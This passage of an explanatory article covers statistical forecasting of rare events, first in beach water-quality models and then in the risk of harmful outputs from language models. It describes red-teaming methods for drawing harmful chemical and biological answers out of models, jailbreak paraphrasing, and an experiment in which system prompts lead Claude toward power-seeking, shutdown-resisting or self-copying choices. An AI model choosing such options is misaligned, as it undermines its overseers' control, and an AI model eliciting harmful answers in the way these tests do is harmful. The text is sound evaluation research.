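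Classification trees did well, as did linear and logistic regression "with threshold tuning". Griffin does not explain the tuning, but the term normally means choosing the alert threshold from past errors, as Francy and Darner did at Huntington. If Griffin means the same, simple models with well-chosen thresholds were competitive with the neural networks.

On average, the models caught 25 percent more poor-water days than the day-old culture did. The summary also reports "equivalent false negative results", which must be a mistake for false positives, because a method that catches more of the same exceedances has fewer false negatives. The summary does not specify whether the gain is 25 percentage points or 25 percent of the culture's detection rate. If the culture caught 30 percent of poor-water days, the models would catch 55 percent under the first reading and 37.5 percent under the second.

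The beaches where models worked well usually had one dominant influence, either rain or stream flow. Models were less likely to work where water quality was deteriorating or exceedances were rare. If water quality is getting worse, past summers are a poor guide to the next one. A beach that exceeds the limit on 3 percent of days provides about three exceedances in a hundred samples, which is too few to fit or test a model.

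After a pilot at three beaches in 2015, the state paid for a daily service at up to 25 beaches. Searcy and Boehm, who worked on the service at Heal the Bay and Stanford University, reported that 17 percent of samples at the 2018 beaches exceeded the standard, and that the same share of predictions were "Poor". The match suggests that the thresholds were reasonable, but warnings issued on a random 17 percent of days would have matched equally well.

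### Testing some beaches to predict others

Quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR), a faster laboratory test, offers a different kind of proxy signal. It copies a stretch of bacterial DNA until there is enough to measure, and gives a result in three to four hours, but it costs two to five times as much as a culture. In *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* (2018), Lucius, Rose and colleagues tried to reduce the expense by testing a few beaches and predicting the rest. Bacteria counts at nearby Chicago beaches often rise and fall together on the same day. For some pairs of beaches, the two counts correlate more strongly with each other than either does with its own count from the day before.

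They grouped similar beaches by location, number of past exceedances and length of breakwater, and picked the most contaminated beach in each group for testing. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the *E. coli* count at the untested beaches. They set the alert threshold to match the 1.8 percent false-alarm rate of Chicago's existing model. Cross-validation on past years suggested that the new model would catch 22 percent of exceedances.

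In the 2017 live trial, the new model caught 11.2 percent of exceedances, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0 percent. At the same 15 beaches, the older model, which relied on the previous day's count, had caught 3.2 percent in 2015 and 3.7 percent in 2016. The paper describes this as a 230 percent increase in sensitivity, but the new model still missed about eight exceedances in nine. About 27 percent of its alerts were correct, which doesn't match the 90 correct and 71 incorrect advisories mentioned in the paper's discussion.

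The trial is hard to interpret because it compared different summers and its five test beaches were not the ones the grouping had selected. Lucius and colleagues had excluded four of the five from the groups as unusual. The model also predicted cultured *E. coli*, but Chicago had paused those cultures, so the researchers checked the predictions against qPCR results for enterococci, another group of gut bacteria. Adding rain, sunlight, wind and lake level made the forecasts worse, cutting detection to 6 percent.

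The strict false-alarm limit also kept detection low. The model's AUROC was 0.753, up from about 0.65 for its predecessor, so it ranked days better, but at a 2 percent false-alarm rate little of that improvement led to better warnings for swimmers. According to the paper, accepting more false alarms might be worthwhile, but nobody has established an acceptable rate. Chicago avoided the question in 2017 by extending qPCR to all 20 beaches.

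Results from Villa Angela in Cleveland had already shown the advantage of testing the beach itself. Weather-based models there had predicted exceedances no better than the previous day's culture. In 2012, a regression that used only the qPCR reading caught 24 of 39 exceedances with one false alarm. Converting the reading directly into a bacteria count, without a regression, caught 31 with two false alarms.

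### Microcystin and the shortage of exceedances

The USGS has tried to extend the method to microcystin, a toxin that some cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) release during blooms. The laboratory test for microcystin can also take up to a day. The proxy signals include pH, streamflow and the fluorescence of chlorophyll and of phycocyanin, a pigment characteristic of cyanobacteria. Models that use only such readings can run in real time. Others add nutrient levels or counts of cyanobacterial genes, which require a water sample.

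Ohio's recreational advisory level for microcystin is 6 micrograms per litre, and water-treatment plants have their own action levels. *Estimating microcystin levels at recreational sites in western Lake Erie and Ohio* describes models for one site that explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation and detected 92 percent of exceedances with no false alarms. These results are far better than any for *E. coli* at Huntington, but the paper says they may change as more data arrive. A detection rate of 92 percent requires at least 12 exceedances, with 11 detected. If there were only 12, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 62 to nearly 100 percent.

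Data are scarce because each site has few samples and blooms are seasonal. *Water Quality, Cyanobacteria, and Environmental Factors and Their Relations to Microcystin Concentrations* (Francy, Graham and colleagues, 2015) reports 46 samples from eight beaches in 2013, an average of fewer than six per beach. A linear regression can also use samples below the limit, but if few are above it, the model has to extrapolate in the range where the manager needs predictions. USGS's *Using models to estimate microcystin concentrations in Ohio recreational and source waters* therefore recommends sampling more often than weekly, on several consecutive days. This captures a bloom's rise and fall, but ten high readings from one bloom are much weaker evidence than ten from separate blooms.

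Combining sites is risky here too. The relation between phycocyanin and microcystin differed from site to site, and even at one site it differed between a hand-held sensor and a nearby continuous monitor. A model could therefore fail when the instrument is changed, even if the water stays the same.

By 2020 the USGS had models for eight Ohio sites. *Predicting microcystin concentration action-level exceedances resulting from cyanobacterial blooms* (2020) reports detection rates above 90 percent at four Lake Erie water-treatment plants with continuous monitors. Francy, Brady and colleagues, who wrote the paper, wanted larger data sets and validation before anyone used the models to make decisions.

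### An accuracy of 85 percent

Newer systems use more elaborate machine learning. In 2026, the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering announced a model that estimates contamination in rivers and other recreational waters up to 24 hours ahead (*AI Tool Predicts E. coli Contamination in Real Time*). The college says the model identified unsafe conditions with "approximately 85% accuracy" and that the study appeared in *Water Research*, but the announcement gives no base rate or error counts.

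As at Huntington, accuracy means little without the base rate. If 15 percent of days are over the limit, a model that never raises an alert is 85 percent accurate, and so is one that catches 85 percent of exceedances with a 15 percent false-alarm rate. If half of the days were over the limit, 85 percent accuracy would be a real achievement. Heberger, Durant and colleagues had already claimed about the same accuracy in *Combining Real-Time Bacteria Models and Uncertainty Analysis for Establishing Health Advisories* (2008) for a lake beach and a boathouse near Boston, using linear regression and an exceedance probability calculated much as at Huntington. The figure alone is therefore not evidence that the newer method is better.

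The college illustrates the need for its model with a 2023 sewage spill into Georgia's Chattahoochee River, which happened after a treatment plant malfunctioned. It does not say that the model would have detected the spill. Rain and streamflow data don't show whether a treatment plant has broken down, so the model could have issued an alert only if the sewage changed something the sensors measure, such as turbidity.

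### Data requirements and yearly refitting

The USGS asks for at least two seasons of data, with samples taken at least weekly and in varied conditions. Managers test the model in a third season and, if it performs well, may use it in the fourth. The third season is a weak test, as 2005 was at Huntington, because one season has few exceedances. The median Great Lakes beach had only 10 in 2012.

Testing has to continue after a model is in use. Francy and colleagues planned to add the 2012 data to every model before the next season, and they saw models as a supplement to sampling, as EPA does. They also suggested that beaches with at least five years of data might cut sampling to once or twice a week and use automated forecasts on the other days. But if staff culture the water on only two days a week, they will detect only about two sevenths of the exceedances and take longer to notice that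 the model has stopped working. In California, a "Poor" prediction leads to the same public warning as a failed sample but does not count for legal compliance.

By 2019 the Great Lakes service covered 25 beaches and one river site. In 2016 Mednick had asked whether local governments could maintain such models without the central model-building that federal money had supported, and answered with "a conditional 'yes'". Heal the Bay took over California's service, with daily predictions for over 20 beaches, according to Stanford University's *Nowcasting water quality*. In New Zealand, a technical report for Marlborough District Council recommends an alert threshold of 20 percent for its rainfall models, which implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and advises adjusting the models with each season's data. It is still unclear how long a model stays accurate without refitting.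 Stanford University's *Stanford researchers develop a new way to forecast beach water quality* describes models that a community could start using after a single day of intensive sampling, but their developers could not yet say how long the predictions would stay accurate.

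## Forecasting language-model failures that a small test misses

A developer who sees no harm in a thousand test prompts can learn little from the rule of three about how bad the worst answer to the next hundred thousand will be. The rule still allows up to 300 harmful answers among them.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to get more information out of the same thousand prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. Two prompts may both have drawn refusals, although one would produce harm once in 1,000 answers and the other once in a billion. A test without any harmful answers can therefore still show which prompts are more likely to produce them. If the highest probabilities rise at a steady rate as the number of prompts grows, the developer can extrapolate to a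 much larger number of prompts.

### Three measures of risk

Let p₁ to pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of the n prompts that the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of these probabilities ("query" is their word for a prompt).
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen value, such as 0.5.
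- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The worst-query risk, the behaviour frequency and the aggregate risk all depend on how high the elicitation probabilities of the rarest prompts are. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, and it is also the forecast of the worst-query risk. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the developer finds the n at which Q(n) reaches the chosen value. If Q(1,000,000) is 0.5, one prompt in a million produces harm at least half the time. To forecast the aggregate risk, the developer runs a simulation that draws n elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

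### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*. It starts by converting each elicitation probability p into an *elicitation score*,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where the logarithms are natural. A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.001 has −1.93 and 0.5 has 0.37. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line extended on this scale can never predict a probability above 1.

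The developer then keeps only the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. This is its survival probability S, the share of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth. Ordinary least squares fits a straight line through the ten points:

log S = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. By definition, one prompt in n scores above the quantile Q_ψ(n), so S equals 1/n there and

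−log n = a × Q_ψ(n) + b,

which gives

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. The sign should be plus, as in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). The final step converts the score back into a probability with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

For example, suppose the top 1 percent of prompts begins at an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 0.1 percent at 0.001. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the line through these two points instead of fitting ten. Its slope a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For one prompt in 100,000, log n is 11.5, so the score is −(11.5 − 22.4) / (−8.0), or about −1.36, and the forecast probability is about 0.02. With the sign as printed, the forecast would be 0.99.

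From the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Extrapolating along the straight line means reducing −log p by another quarter for every further factor of ten in rarity. Two more steps bring −log p to 3.89, and p to 0.02. A simpler extrapolation, in which p itself rises tenfold at each step, would have given 0.1, and soon afterwards a probability above 1.

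The same line gives the other two forecasts. About one prompt in 7 million should have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1, and only about one in 100 billion should have a probability of at least 0.5. Among 100,000 prompts, the 1,000 riskiest would together produce an average of about 0.5 harmful answers. They alone bring the aggregate risk to about 40 percent, even though the riskiest prompt produces harm only about one time in 50.

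### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value above x is

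S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner term exp(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε. So log S(x) is approximately −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues motivate that assumption by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing effort rises. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst resembles a crude search for harmful ones, so they suggest that its results may improve in the same regular way. They present this as intuition, and the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts work.

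The forecast can also fail when the maxima of the scores tend towards a Gumbel distribution. This is true of normally distributed scores, but the logarithm of their survival probability curves steadily downwards. A short stretch of the curve looks straight, so a line extended from it over several factors of ten will give too high a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore explicitly assume that the line stays nearly straight out to the number of prompts the model receives in use. They also require the test to contain the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that reliably defeats the model's refusals, a test of 1,000 will probably include none, and its ten highest scores will describe only prompts without the trick.

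### Nineteen substances

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote one question about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training to generate 100,000 prompts per question, all meant to draw out the answer without containing it. They removed any prompt that mentioned the answer's key word. They ran the remaining prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which are the versions before safety training.

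To find the true worst prompt among tens of thousands, the researchers needed an elicitation probability for every one, and sampling each many times would have taken too much compute. They used two stand-ins that are faster to compute. The first is the probability that the model answers with one particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The second is the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it corresponds to the case where an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

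They repeatedly divided the prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, used the test set to forecast the result for the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value. The comparison method, which they call log-normal, fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test prompts and uses that curve to estimate the extremes. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from the experiment on misaligned choices described below.

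| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety forecast but smaller than the log-normal error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal error. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to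 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of forecasts, and the log-normal method did so in 72 percent.

The gap between the methods is widest for behaviour frequency. For these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and included only cases where the harmful behaviour was too rare to appear in the test. The log-normal method's error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test sets got larger. More data cannot help when the curve has the wrong shape, because the many ordinary prompts determine the fit and the few dangerous ones hardly affect it. A small error in the height of the tail also becomes a large error in frequency. In the worked example, changing the chosen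 probability from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the frequency by a factor of about 15,000.

Jones and colleagues halved the error in behaviour frequency, to about 0.4, by averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random test sets. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which prompts happen to be in the test set, and a developer with only one test set cannot reduce this error by averaging.

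To study aggregate risk, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had. The risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. A developer who looks only for reliable jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals, would miss this risk.

### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 if almost all of a prompt's answers were harmless. They excluded any substance for which at least one of 100 initial prompts had produced harmful answers half the time or more.

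Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In plain probability, the average error was 0.12 according to the paper's appendix and 0.172 according to its main text. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave average errors of 0.47 orders of magnitude and 0.29 in plain probability. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75 percent of cases, but the paper gives no matching false-alarm rate.

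These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, but the task was also easier because the probabilities were larger and the deployment sets held at most 10,000 prompts. With 100 samples per prompt, the experiment could not record nonzero probabilities below 1 percent, so it could not check forecasts in the range where the fixed-sentence errors were worst.

Another experiment studied harm that no user asks for. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a legal assistant". Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which was misaligned because it involved gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The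 elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

In their summary on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues report a main result of 0.05 for the average error in probability, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Those averages include questions for which a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned option the more likely choice, so the developer would not have needed a forecast. On the remaining questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

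They also tried using the forecasts to plan a search for harmful prompts. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and they used the forecast to predict which option would find the worse prompt. The prediction was right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. It was right in 79 percent of the settings where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

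### Stand-ins, ten points and a fixed population

The first weakness is that the elicitation probability is an imperfect measure of harm. Checking for a fixed sentence misses most harmful answers, and a key word can appear in a harmless warning. Some of the 19 target answers would also be of little use to an attacker. For example, one question asks which strain of anthrax the Aum Shinrikyo cult used, which is a matter of historical record. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the reliance on "hand-crafted proxies" and propose a less compute-intensive way to estimate the probability that a judge would find an answer harmful. They also apply extreme value theory to those estimates and report accurate predictions of the average and worst harm on unseen prompts.

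The forecast also rests on very little data. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), such estimates normally use only a small part of the sample, so their uncertainty depends on that part. In the worked example, if the top 0.1 percent of prompts began at 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would rise from 0.02 to about 0.06. If it began at 0.0005, the forecast would fall to about 0.006. Doubling or halving this one measurement therefore produces a tenfold range in the forecast. Jones and colleagues say that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates and suggest adding them.

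The experiments cover deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because the researchers had to know the true answer to check their forecasts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the method to extend to such scales, since on a logarithmic plot this takes "only slightly more extrapolation". But a bend in the tail could cause larger errors over that distance, and no experiment has checked whether this happens.

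Finally, the method assumes that test prompts and deployed prompts come from one unchanging population. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often be representative of future use, but note that users find new applications and attackers adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change a prompt's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two populations of prompts that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases.

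### A test on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, independently tested the method on prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

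In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to show a large error, but the typical error over 200 random divisions of the same prompts was still a factor of about 30. An offensive first word is as crude a stand-in as a key word, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous instructions. It still makes it less reassuring that Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts from a few templates, whereas real prompts are more varied, so a small test is more likely to miss a rare and risky kind.

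Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into parts to explain such failures. If the test lacks a risky kind of prompt, the forecast is too low. If the tail bends, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on how it bends. Some error remains even with a perfectly straight tail and a representative test, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next.

This last part also pushes the forecast upwards on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its actual rarity varies, and on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that. This makes the fitted line too steep, so it overstates how fast risk grows. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast is as high as it should be for a deployment about 460 times the size of the test. In the worked example, that would raise the forecast from 0.02 to 0.04.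 The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further beyond the test, which fits Jones and colleagues' observation that their overestimates did too. A different estimate of each score's rarity can remove the bias, but not the random variation.

No formula can forecast failures on a kind of prompt missing from the small test if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until the straight-line forecast is accurate. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a light version of this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

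This approach can make a forecast accurate by making the model worse. In another experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Training without a safeguard cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

Other work from 2026 extends the idea more than it tests it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts an attacker's success rate after many attempts from the rate after a few. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes Jones and colleagues' method as suited to predicting when rare failures will emerge at scale, and offers a different method for measuring the probability of a single rare event.

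### Forecasting during live use

Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could also run the method on live traffic. The highest elicitation probability so far would indicate how close the model is to the harmful behaviour, and the fitted line would estimate how much longer the service could run at low risk. Suppose the company in the worked example wants to keep the highest elicitation probability below 0.05. The line reaches that limit at about 800,000 prompts, so the company would have until then to correct the model.

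This use depends even more on the few highest scores. If the top 0.1 percent of scores began at 0.002, the company would reach its limit after about 70,000 prompts. If it began at 0.0005, the company would reach it after about 70 million. Live use would at least supply new prompts every day, so the company could refit the line, as the USGS refits its beach equations, and notice when users' prompts change. It would also have to keep measuring elicitation probabilities, either by sampling hundreds of answers to each prompt it checks or by using a proxy that takes less computation.

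Each alert would apply to the whole service. It would mean that the model was likely to receive a dangerous prompt soon, but it would not identify the prompt. The company could therefore respond by retraining the model or restricting access, but not by blocking a particular message. Jones and colleagues did not test the proposal or choose an alert threshold.

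## Measuring very small probabilities of harmful output

Forecasts across prompts begin with the elicitation probability of each test prompt. The direct way to measure this probability is to send the same prompt to the model thousands of times and have a judge check every answer. Jones and colleagues mostly used stand-ins for this measurement to avoid so much sampling and judging. When harm is rare, nearly all the sampled answers are harmless and provide little information, so several research groups have looked for ways to get the same estimate with fewer samples.

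### The cost of repeated sampling

Suppose a prompt has elicitation probability p and the tester samples n answers. The natural estimate of p is the share of answers that are harmful. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

√((1 − p) / (p × n)), or about 1 / √(p × n) when p is small.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of harmful answers in the sample, whose expected value is p × n. At p = 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, so the relative standard error is about 100 percent, and about 37 percent of such samples contain none. A sample of a million contains 100 on average, which reduces the error to 10 percent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the same accuracy takes about 100 billion answers for an event with a probability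 of one in a billion.

The same arithmetic applies to live use. If a model receives a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat these two figures as equal, but they differ because a million queries sometimes produce two or more harmful answers and often produce none.

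### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*, an established statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes the answer x, and A(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

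p = Σ P(x) × h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by A(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ A(x) × [P(x) / A(x)] × h(x).

This is the average value of [P(x) / A(x)] × h(x) over answers from the altered model. The tester can therefore draw n answers from that model and calculate

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / A(x).

The likelihood ratio w(x) is the answer's weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p. This holds however much the alteration changed the model, as long as the altered model has some chance of writing every harmful answer that the original could write.

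In an ideal case, the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and its harmful answers have the same relative frequencies as the original's. If p is 0.0001, each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model, so it has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. The number of harmful answers has a standard deviation of about 11, so the relative standard error is about 4.5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million answers to be as accurate.

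Yang and colleagues give a formula that also covers less ideal cases. In slightly rearranged form, it is

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × n).

Here r is the share of the altered model's answers that are harmful. D is the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their mean, so it measures how unequal those weights are. In the ideal case, r is 0.5 and D is 0.

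The variance becomes very large when the altered model hardly ever writes some of the original model's harmful answers. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.00005 in the original model. The altered model writes the first kind half the time but the second only once in a million answers, so their weights are 0.0001 and 50. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About once in 2,000 attempts, one such answer will appear and raise the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. These outcomes average out to the correct 0.0001, so the method is still unbiased, but its relative standard error is about 2,200 percent, compared with about 450 percent for ordinary sampling with 500 answers.

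A tester who saw only the typical result would have no reason to suspect a problem, because all the harmful answers in it would have the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the observed weights to prove that the altered model covers all the ways harm can occur. Long answers make the problem worse. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model were 5 percent more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight would be about 17,000. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the original model, so Angell and colleagues tune its strength.

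### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Before testing this method, Angell and colleagues measured how much they would miss by checking only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreaks. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five open models, or about 3.1 million answers per model. They also recorded each model's greedy answer to each request, the one produced by always picking the most probable next token.

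| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples it answered more of them harmfully. The last column of the table does not measure how often the models respond harmfully, because a request with an elicitation probability of only 0.0001 has a 63 percent chance of being counted there.

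With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues found a similar advantage for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. They tested each with 20 leading but harmless questions. The advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

This experiment could not have shown a saving as large as the 10,000-fold one in the ideal case, because the reference used only 10,000 samples. The reference is also imprecise for the rarest harm. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent, and at p = 0.0001 the reference is typically based on a single harmful answer. In the main comparison, Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harm (26 percent of requests for Llama-3.1-8B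 and 82 percent for Olmo-3-7B). A request with an elicitation probability of 0.00001 would therefore enter the comparison only about one time in ten, with a reference value at least ten times too high.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the importance sampling method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were 31 percent too low for disinformation, 44 percent too low for hate and harassment, and 129 percent too high for illegal goods. The reference probabilities were 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent. For probabilities of that size, a single run of ordinary sampling with 1,024 samples has a relative standard error of about 19, 16 and 62 percent, so importance sampling seems not to have reduced the number of samples needed.

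This probably happened because the altered model in this rerun was hardly more harmful than the original. Only 2.3, 1.9 and 0.4 percent of its answers were harmful. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned this one poorly, but a developer who applied it to a new model could make the same mistake.

Their own method samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups, using the model's internal activations at first and the judge's score later. It then copies answers in groups that have few, because these may turn out harmful, and drops some from crowded groups. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate remains unbiased. In a test on toxic children's stories with a probability of about 0.00001, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

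In the same test, judging by the spread of its estimates, Angell and colleagues' method needed about 1.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling to reach the same variance. Occasional large overestimates strongly affect this measure. The method estimated zero in only 11 percent of runs, whereas ordinary sampling with the same budget would do so in about 84 percent.

Yang and colleagues report much larger savings from an altered model trained for each event. They tested two small models on more than 300 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For such an event, a tester can obtain a reliable reference value without waiting for the token to appear, by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the token at each step until it first appears. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the average saving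 over ordinary sampling was more than 800-fold, after accounting for training. There is no comparable way to obtain a reference value for harmful answers in general, so estimates of real harm are much harder to check at these probabilities.

### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to study how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst paraphrase.

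Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, because the highest is often too high by chance. The researchers therefore also took 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, in both the original wording and the worst paraphrase. With the worst paraphrase, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. So the effect is real, and measuring one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

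To forecast the risk from unseen requests, Angell and colleagues divided the 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30 percent for evaluation and the rest as a simulated deployment. Let F be the share of evaluation requests whose elicitation probability is at or below some level. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is then

1 − Fⁿ.

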